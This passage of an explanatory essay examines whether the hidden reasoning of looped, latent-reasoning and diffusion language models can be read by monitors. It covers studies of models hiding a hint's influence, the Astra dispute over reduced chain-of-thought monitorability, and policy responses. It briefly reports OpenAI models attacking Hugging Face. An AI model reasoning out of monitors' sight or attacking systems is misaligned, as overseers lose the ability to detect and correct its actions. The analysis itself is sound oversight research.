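They found no evidence that looped models were systematically less monitorable than non-looped models matched on size or depth. The models also differed in training data and later training, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, for four, six and eight loops. When they asked the models to hide the hint's influence, more loops made the chain of thought less revealing on some tasks but not on others.

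Changes in accuracy don't seem to explain the declines. Across tasks and models, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in monitorability was only −0.126. But accuracy was about the same at eight loops as at four, Ouro's default, so the extra loops apparently added little reasoning ability. A large model trained from the start to use many loops might keep much more of its reasoning out of the text, but researchers don't yet have an open model on which to test this.

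## Can the hidden steps of looped, latent-reasoning and diffusion models be read?

A model that reasons in vectors is easier to oversee, and has a lower opaque serial depth, if someone can translate the vectors into words. Looped, latent-reasoning and diffusion models all pass vectors from one round of computation to the next, so researchers know which vectors to examine.

### Why every loop ends in a valid output

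Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. Two layers run once at the start, a core of four then repeats, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction. During training, the number of repeats varied at random around an average of 32, so the final layers had to make a good prediction from the core's state after almost any number of loops. If $h_i$ is the state after loop *i* and *C* stands for the final layers, then

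$$p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

is what the model would output if it stopped there. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, therefore call this readout exact. The logit lens is only an approximation on an ordinary transformer, whose middle layers never had to produce an output.

Ouro always ran four loops in training, but the training scored its prediction after each one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, give the objective for each token as

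$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell^{(t)} - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the loss after loop *t* and $p_t$ is the probability that a learned "exit gate" stops the model there. The entropy *H* is high when the gate spreads its probability over several loops. Without this term, the gate would drift toward the last loop, and the earlier outputs would get little training.

These methods make the state readable only at the end of a loop. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the logit lens throughout Ouro-2.6B. The lens's top word matched the word the model went on to write at 64% to 71% of positions at the ends of loops, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop.

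### What the outputs of each loop show

Cui and Ye decoded Huginn's hidden state after each of 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. When they asked what starfish are classified as, the model first spread its probability over the four options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". The model switched its answer like this in 32% of cases. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model also took 54% more loops to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when the same questions had unrelated wrong options.

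Cui and Ye interpret this as search and error correction. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal, but only 52% of reversals ended on the right answer. The questions that produce reversals may also differ from the rest in other ways. The readout shows which option is ahead after each loop, but not why the model switched.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate steps in Huginn and found little sign of them. They had the model answer short arithmetic problems, such as 2 × 3 + 1, without writing anything else. If the loops worked like a written chain of thought, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the final answer, 7. In 67 problems that the model got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few loops, and the final answer ranked higher. The order reversed at around the sixth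 loop in most examples, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Their results also depended on the decoding method. At the end of a loop, Huginn's final layers decoded the state into digits, while the logit lens decoded the same state into words such as "friendships" and "impulse". After the core's first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the final layers produced words such as "clarification". The final layers had only received states from the end of a loop, so their failure to produce digits at other points does not show that the numbers were missing from the state.

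There may also have been little hidden reasoning to find. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, reports that extra loops dramatically improve performance on reasoning tasks. But when Lu and colleagues suppressed Huginn's written chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and further loops did not help. With a written chain of thought, accuracy was 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly they marked the answers.

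For most tokens, the later loops don't change the prediction. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, studied eight looped models. In six of them, including four versions of Ouro, the top prediction for 76% to 89% of answer tokens was final after one loop. In Huginn, it was final for 33% of tokens after one loop and reached 90% only after 8 to 11 of the 16 loops. In a test that held the preceding text fixed, *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a version of Huginn that stopped after 8 of 32 loops matched the full run 94.4% of the time.

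An overseer could therefore record the output of every loop and examine only the tokens where the output changes from one loop to the next. But a change may affect only the wording. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much reasoning took place, because Olszowiec and colleagues found that this number hardly varied between the easiest and hardest maths problems in their set.

Zhu and colleagues treat changes in a model's answer between loops as evidence of faithful reasoning, in contrast to models that settle on an answer first and then write a chain of thought to justify it. They asked the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro whether pairs of questions from the website Quora had the same meaning. Its answer after loop 2 matched its final answer, after loop 4, for only 36.1% of 1,000 pairs, and its answer after loop 3 matched for 55.1%. But with only two possible answers, random guesses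 would agree about half the time. The low agreement also means that the answer after loop 2 was a poor preview of the final one on these pairs.

### Do shared weights make a model easier to analyse?

Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, so it is as deep as an ordinary 192-layer model but has the parameters of a 48-layer one. One argument holds that it should be easier to analyze than the 192-layer model, because it has a quarter as many layers to study and produces valid outputs at three extra points. By the same argument, it should be harder to analyze than the 48-layer model, because it does four times as much computation with the same weights and a layer may play a different role in each loop.

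Some evidence suggests that analysts can reuse their work from one loop to the next. Wang and Reid fitted the J-lens separately to different loops of Huginn and got almost identical results (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a lens fitted to one loop works for the others. The match was looser for Ouro, averaging 0.885. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each loop often repeats the stages an ordinary model goes through once, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction. In Huginn and two other models, each layer's output also settled to the same state in every loop, while in Ouro it kept drifting.

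However, a layer with the same weights in every loop can affect the answer differently each time. When Wang and Reid measured each layer's effect on Ouro's final output, two passes through the same layer were no more alike than passes through different layers, so in that respect Ouro resembled an ordinary 192-layer network.

The valid outputs are also less useful than a chain of thought. The next loop receives the whole vector, which has 2,048 numbers in Ouro, rather than the token a reader decodes from it. The vector can carry other information while still satisfying the training objective. A reader also gets only one token per loop instead of the sentences in a chain of thought.

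Models of equal depth may also differ in how much they can reason without writing out steps. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to solve nested arithmetic without writing any intermediate steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer model scored 34.8%, while a model that ran three layers four times scored 92.2%. If the same is true of large language models, a looped model could leave more of its reasoning unwritten than an ordinary model of equal depth. No controlled comparison has settled this, because the released looped models differ from ordinary ones in size, data and training as well as architecture.

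### Latent chains of thought

The vectors in a continuous latent chain of thought need not correspond to words. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested two such models, Coconut and CODI. Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out its steps and replaces them one at a time with latent vectors. CODI learns alongside a model that writes out its steps, and training makes the two models' internal vectors match at one key token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe built each on both GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent steps.

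When Dilgren and Wiegreffe shortened or entirely removed the latent reasoning on two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut solves these puzzles by searching many possibilities in parallel in its latent steps, but that search can't be necessary if the model reaches the same answers without those steps.

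Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps or after written steps. This let them separate the benefit of the steps from the benefit of training on worked solutions. On the puzzles, latent steps changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with answering immediately, so the apparent advantage of latent reasoning came from the training.

On arithmetic word problems, cutting the latent steps short did change the answers. Even there, the steps brought little benefit in the four models that could also answer immediately. They raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one, lowered it by 2.4 in another, and changed it by less than a point in the other two.

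The arithmetic problems have known solutions to look for. In one, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to each vector, kept the ten highest-ranked tokens, and checked whether the numbers in a correct solution appeared in a possible order. For this problem, 30, 40 and 70 each reached first place, in that order. The share of correctly answered problems with a complete solution was:

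| Where the numbers could come from | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| latent vectors only | 65% | 8% to 17% |
| latent vectors or the question | 93% | 65% to 71% |

So most of the models stored the results of steps, but not the numbers that went into them. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. When a model's answer was wrong, its vectors still encoded a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, but they encoded a wrong one more strongly.

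An overseer usually has no known solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method. It takes the top-ranked whole number at each step and looks for a calculation that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes to match. For example, if a crossword takes 12 minutes instead of 10, the decoded 30 should become 36.

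For Coconut on GPT-2, this method recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower. Failure to decode a solution is therefore a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but the method works worst on the mistakes an overseer most needs to explain.

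Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama lowered Coconut's rate by up to 49 points but changed CODI's by no more than 8. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that both models may be readable only because they learned from written solutions. If a model learned latent reasoning during pretraining instead, its training would do less to keep its steps close to words.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma writes 256 tokens at a time on a "canvas" that it revises as a whole. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary MoE model that Google adapted it from.

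The canvas starts as random tokens. At each step the model predicts a token for every position, using information from both earlier and later positions. It keeps the predictions it is most confident of and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It can still change a token it has kept. Usually after 12 to 16 steps, and after 48 at most, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

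The model also passes on a vector for each position, which is an average of all the tokens' vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the canvas shows only one of the two words, but the vector contains both. The model's opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read these vectors:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
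|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between steps | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between steps, 48 steps | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is thus either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as Gemma 4. At the usual number of steps, the higher figure would be about a third as large.

To find out which applies, Engels and colleagues erased from the vectors the information about every token with a probability below 3%. Scores on coding, maths and science tests did not fall. On 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens, even in the earliest steps, were identical or similar to a token that ended up within ten positions in the final text. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the text.

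The check is lenient, because a common word such as "the" often has a match within ten positions by chance. The vectors also contain the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, which could carry additional information. Redwood Research's stricter rule counts a weighted mixture of tokens as opaque, so the lower depth figure would not apply under it.

Engels and colleagues also tested monitorability with a monitor that reads only the finished text, and DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. But its chains of thought in these tests filled several canvases, and it works like an ordinary model from one canvas to the next, so the result might not hold for reasoning within a single canvas.

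Some of that reasoning happens out of order. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to give the answer before its reasoning. After four steps the canvas said 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, worked out the later terms, and then replaced the digit with "Gold". The finished text doesn't show the replaced 3, so a monitor would have to see the intermediate canvases to follow the calculation.

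Engels and colleagues warn that later models may not be as transparent as DiffusionGemma, whose transparency relies on the weighted average keeping the vectors close to those of real tokens. They expect that a different design, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final outcome, could make the vectors much more opaque. Larger canvases would also leave room for more reasoning within each one.

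### A reason or only a current answer?

Engels and colleagues distinguish understanding a snapshot of a computation from understanding the process that connects the snapshots. Most of the evidence in these studies is about snapshots. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, calls being able to decode a value "representational rather than causal evidence", an objection that also applies to probes.

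Training rewards the output after each loop for predicting the next token, so that output is the model's current answer. An intermediate step in the reasoning is usually a different word. Wang and Reid gave Ouro the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Using the J-lens, they found words for footwear inside loop 1 and "Italy" inside loop 2. "Italy" explains the answer but isn't the next word of the sentence, so an overseer who reads only the loop's output could miss it.

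Wang and Reid then replaced intermediate concepts of this kind with others. When they edited loops 2 to 4 of Ouro, the final answer changed as predicted in 38% of trials, close to the 42% in an ordinary transformer. Such concepts therefore help cause at least some answers. Editing loop 2 alone worked in only 21% of trials, because the later loops rebuilt the original concept from the context.

In Huginn, early loops seem to matter much less. The model receives the prompt again at every loop, and Wang and Reid changed one word of the prompt while the loops were running. Even when they made the change at loop 12 of 16, the model gave the answer to the new prompt in every test. Its final answer therefore depends mainly on the prompt and the last few loops. When Huginn's decoded outputs change from "fish" to "echinoderm", the earlier answer is not necessarily a step toward the later one.

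The numbers decoded from Coconut's and CODI's latent steps are better candidates for reasons, because they are intermediate results and change correctly when the question changes. This shows that the numbers depend on the question, but not that the final answer depends on the numbers, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no causal claim. Engels and colleagues cite other studies of latent reasoning that used activation patching on the latent steps and saw the expected changes in behaviour. A decoded step can therefore be part of the reason for the answer in models that learn from written solutions.

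## Could interpretability decide which architecture is built?

So far, developers have mostly chosen architectures for speed, cost or accuracy, and interpretability researchers have then adapted their tools to those architectures.

### Models built to be understood

None of the largest models with published designs appears to have an architecture chosen for interpretability. NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Marin team justified their designs mainly by performance, cost or training stability.

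The exceptions are small or experimental. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B around named concepts, but Kimi K3 is about 330 times larger. Anthropic's 50-billion-parameter SoLU model, from 2022, is probably the largest language model with a component chosen for interpretability, but it was a research model, and its gain in interpretable neurons was small enough to be due to chance.

In Google's work on DiffusionGemma, researchers tested how readable the vectors between the model's steps were after it had been built, which is the more usual order. Their results could therefore influence later designs but not DiffusionGemma's own.

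The developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures. A company may have rejected a design because nobody could monitor it, and outsiders would probably never hear of the decision. The one well-known dispute about transparency and architecture in a frontier model, over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, became public through a leak.

### What the 2025 position paper asked for

The background to that dispute is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with 41 authors. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and two researchers who later criticised OpenAI over Astra, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

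The paper recommends that developers create evaluations of CoT monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, developers might consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. The paper names models that reason in continuous vectors as a threat to monitorability, and cites the work that introduced Huginn.

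The paper allows for some loss of monitorability. In another of its examples, a developer reasonably accepts a small loss because a training method makes the model much better aligned. The paper also warns that firm commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out more effective safety measures.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which loops layers as Huginn and Ouro do, in its forthcoming model Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, writes that the method applies to part of the architecture and is a way to reduce the computing power each prompt requires.

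The first reactions were severe. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Some researchers evidently thought the industry had such a line, although the position paper had not drawn one.

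Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that OpenAI cared deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring. Hashim notes that in the reply Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

A factor of two is tiny compared with the thousandfold increase that a long latent chain of thought allows. It is also about what ordinary growth would produce. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will grow by about 22% a year if training computation keeps growing at its current rate. Astra came about three and a half years after GPT-4, and $1.22^{3.5}$ is about 2. If OpenAI's models have followed a similar trend, Astra may be no deeper than an unlooped model of its generation would have been.

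However, outsiders cannot check the figure, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture and Pachocki did not explain how the company counts depth. If Astra's loops share a cache, as in the scheme proposed for Huginn, a count that covered only one token would understate the depth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released on 3 September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read the chain of thought, either alone or with the actions, did worse on Astra for most lengths of reasoning, while a monitor that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, which omitted the evidence the monitor needed. On two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were as long as Sol's.

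The system card also includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how hard a competition maths problem each model could solve without writing out its reasoning. Based on problems that each model solved half the time, Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and Astra's was 30.9. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI did not test whether the model could evade a monitor in practice.

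If the time horizons are even roughly right, Pachocki's figure is less reassuring. A model of modest depth can apparently do far more unwritten reasoning than its predecessor, so capping depth is not enough to keep reasoning in the text.

It is unclear how much the loops contributed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. But controlling a chain of thought is a different ability from reasoning without one, and OpenAI reported in November that some architectural changes improve the latter. Recurrence could therefore have lengthened Astra's time horizon even if it had no effect on control.

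### The critics' case and the defence

Many of the critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra. They told Kahn that other companies would probably copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in ways that humans could not follow at all. Some also think a norm against trading monitorability for performance will last only if no company makes an exception, however small. Looping makes it easier to take the technique further, because a developer can deepen a model by running the same layers more times, without training and storing the extra parameters that new layers would need.

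Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, used an incident from July 2026 to illustrate what would be lost without monitorability. Several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reading the attacking models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

Astra's defenders reply that looping matters only because it adds depth. Critics did not treat adding layers to ordinary transformers as a crisis, and Wang and colleagues found no systematic loss of monitorability in small looped models. This is a good answer to the worry about Astra's own depth, but a much weaker one to the worry about its successors, because it gives the next developer no reason to stop at a factor of two.

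OpenAI's conduct only partly matches the position paper's recommendations. The company published its monitorability results, including unfavourable ones. But the system card's section on data and training doesn't describe Astra's architecture, and Pachocki promised further details later. OpenAI could reply that the paper asked developers to document designs that lack a monitorable chain of thought, and that Astra still has one.

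OpenAI also promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it gives no figure for the limit. The problem extends beyond one company's choice of architecture. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

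### Does a cap on depth count?

If OpenAI would otherwise have used more loops, then concern for transparency shaped Astra's architecture, and Astra may be the first frontier model for which outsiders know this. The influence was limited, since OpenAI apparently used recurrence for efficiency and restricted it for legibility. The restriction also protects only the written reasoning and doesn't make the vectors inside the loops easier to read.

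OpenAI's limit on the number of loops in Astra had an effect only if Astra would have kept improving beyond it. Every extra loop takes more computation, and more loops don't always help, as the tests of Ouro showed. To show whether the limit had an effect, OpenAI would have to compare the number of loops it chose with the number that gave the best performance for the computation used. Pachocki's reply included no such comparison.

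### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The best-known case for choosing interpretable designs comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 article has its thesis in its title: *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation added to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model.
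2. In high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, people may rely on the explanation in exactly the cases where it is wrong.
3. For many such decisions, an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.

So nobody should use the opaque model for those decisions. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, but a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicts new arrests about as well. One rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences. A defendant can check whether the court has applied such a rule correctly.

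The claim about accuracy is the hardest to transfer to language models. Rudin made it mainly for tables of data whose columns already mean something, like age or number of offences. Text has no such columns, and weight-sparse transformers, the language models that come closest to a readable mechanism, need a lot of compute. No design covered here would be interpretable in Rudin's sense, which requires that a person can follow the whole model. Even a perfectly labelled MoE model would have tens of thousands of experts, too many for a person to follow.

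The claim about explanations transfers better. An SAE or a circuit is an approximate account of a network, and it can fail in the cases that matter. But an overseer doesn't always need a complete account. A monitor that detects most attempts at sabotage can be valuable even if it leaves most of the computation unexplained.

Rudin also made a weaker proposal, that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same problem. This doesn't assume that the interpretable methods are just as good. For a looped language model, the equivalent would be to report how an unlooped model performs with the same compute, which would show what the developer gained from the extra depth.

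### The argument for avoiding some recurrent designs

Researchers at Google DeepMind have remarked that developers might avoid recurrent designs. This is a smaller demand than Rudin's, because developers would only have to refrain from one kind of change to models they already know how to build. The argument is that overseers currently learn a great deal from written reasoning, partly because transformers need it for hard problems. A design that can carry long chains of reasoning in vectors removes that need, and researchers can't yet read such vectors well enough to replace the text. On this view, developers should stay with designs that keep long reasoning in words, as long as those designs remain competitive.

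The step about reading vectors is the best supported, given the limits of the decoding methods that Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried on small models. The final condition is less secure, because if looping greatly reduces the cost of running a model, as Kahn suggests it can, refraining from it will become more expensive over time.

The word "recurrent" is also too broad for a rule. A ban on recurrence would forbid Mamba and Kimi K3, even though their linear updates add only moderate serial depth. If the ban named "recurrent networks" but did not cover latent chains of thought, it would permit a far deeper design. A rule about opaque serial depth would address the concern more directly, although Astra's results suggest that depth is only part of that concern.

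### Would a transparent design cost too much?

The simplest objection is that developers compete on ability for a given cost, so they will reject any design that makes a model noticeably worse. If dense models turned out to be easier to interpret, a developer who chose one for that reason would give up the large speedup that the Marin team got from MoE layers. Weight sparsity is out of the question for a frontier model because it requires a hundred times as much computing power, and training a frontier model already uses most of the computing power its developer can obtain.

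But lost efficiency can't be the whole explanation. SoLU with LayerNorm and bilinear layers both sacrifice very little efficiency, and the large models described here use neither. These designs have offered too little benefit to make developers switch, which suggests that a design with a large benefit might still persuade them, even if it needed, say, 10% or 20% more computation. Researchers have yet to demonstrate such a design at scale.

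Competition makes even a moderate cost hard to accept. A developer that pays for a more transparent design bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to the people a dangerous model might have harmed. A rival that doesn't pay can sell a better model at the same price. Each company may then choose the less transparent design, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

The developer gets some of the benefit, however. OpenAI uses chains of thought to monitor its own agents and investigate incidents, so a model it can't monitor is a worse product for OpenAI too. Each company therefore has a reason to keep some monitorability even without an agreement, though probably less than society would want.

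### Can the tools follow any architecture?

If researchers can adapt their interpretability tools to each new architecture, developers have little reason to choose an architecture because existing tools work on it. Researchers have already adapted most of their main tools to Mamba, a state space model.

That record concerns small models, and researchers were still adapting basic tools to Mamba in 2025 and 2026, after developers had moved on to large hybrids. A design can also be harder to interpret than a transformer even when the same tools work on it, as the mixed results from Mamba's recurrent state show.

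No proven replacement for written reasoning exists yet. OpenAI lists methods based on activations among the alternatives it is investigating, and says there is "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Relying on future tools is risky because the models that require them may arrive first.

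Developers have better grounds for avoiding a few extreme designs than for choosing one mainstream design over another. Studies comparing the internals of MoE and dense models disagree about which are easier to interpret. Theory gives a firmer answer for written reasoning, because a model with long latent chains or persistent latent memory *can* do far more reasoning outside its text.

### Does MoE deserve priority in research?

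Contributors to the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, have debated whether interpretability researchers should give MoE models priority. The debate is relevant here because the amount of interpretability work done on an architecture affects how interpretable it becomes in practice.

One argument for prioritizing MoE models is that the largest open models use this architecture, so a method that works only on dense models may be useless on the systems that most need oversight. Another is that the router already divides each layer into parts, which may be a better starting point for analysis than neurons scattered across a dense layer.

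The case against is that most of an MoE model is familiar, so many tools for dense transformers carry over. MoE models are also awkward to study because researchers must store all the parameters, not just the active ones. And if experts are bundles of unrelated features, as Lasy and colleagues argue, the router's division may be the wrong one to study.

A sensible compromise is to develop methods on small dense models and test them early on MoE models. Several of the methods researchers now use to explain experts, including SAEs, began on small dense models. But researchers who prioritize MoE models because developers use them are adapting their research to the architecture. To influence which architecture developers build, they would have to show a difference in interpretability large enough to outweigh the difference in cost.

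### When a costlier design is worth choosing

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer can train a looped model for \$1 billion, or an equally capable unlooped one for \$1.2 billion. The model will work as an agent inside banks. The developer estimates a 5% chance that it will at some point attempt something seriously harmful. A monitor would catch 70% of such attempts by the looped model and 90% by the unlooped one, because the unlooped model has to write down more of its plans.

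The chance of a harmful attempt that nobody catches is then 1.5% for the looped model (5% × 30%) and 0.5% for the unlooped one (5% × 10%). The unlooped model lowers the risk by one percentage point but costs \$200 million more. It is the better choice if an uncaught attempt would cause more than \$20 billion of damage, and the looped model is better if the damage would be less. For example, the lower risk is worth \$500 million if the damage would be \$50 billion, but only \$50 million if it would be \$5 billion.

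But suppose the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the \$50 billion. The lower risk is then worth \$50 million to the developer, so it builds the looped model even though society as a whole would be worse off. In practice, a developer would also have trouble estimating any of these numbers. Interpretability research could supply only the difference in the monitor's success rate, and no controlled experiment has measured that for large models.

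### What could make interpretability binding

The mildest requirement would be disclosure. Redwood Research has proposed that developers report how much opaque serial reasoning their architectures allow. Its measure, NLS depth, suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training, and publishing a single number reveals little else about a design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was an informal disclosure of this kind, but it lacked a definition that would let anyone compare Astra with another company's model.

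To be useful, a report would have to cover the longest path through a whole response, including any path through a cache that loops share, and state whether the model keeps vectors from one conversation to the next. If it does, depth has no fixed limit. Astra's results suggest that developers should also report the model's capability without chain of thought. draganover notes that OpenAI has already published how this capability varies with the perplexity of its base models.

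The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary disclosure by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can use a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, to show that they comply. For each such model, signatories send a report that includes a high-level description of its architecture to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that this turns the position paper's request for reports on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office.

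The code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one of several possible safety measures, but it sets no minimum level of monitorability and forbids no architecture. The AI Office can ask a developer why it chose a looped design, but it has no agreed standard for judging the answer.

Liability could change the developer's calculation directly. In the invented example, making the developer pay for all of the damage would raise the value of the safer design from \$50 million to \$500 million, more than its extra cost. In product liability cases, courts in many American states already ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claimant could argue that a slightly more expensive model without loops was such an alternative.

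American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product, and the claimant would also have to show that the alternative design would have prevented the harm, which current interpretability research could rarely establish. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to claimants. It expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into.

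Liability is also a weaker deterrent against the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth \$10 billion would lose no more in a disaster that costs \$50 billion than in one that costs \$10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more to prevent the larger one.
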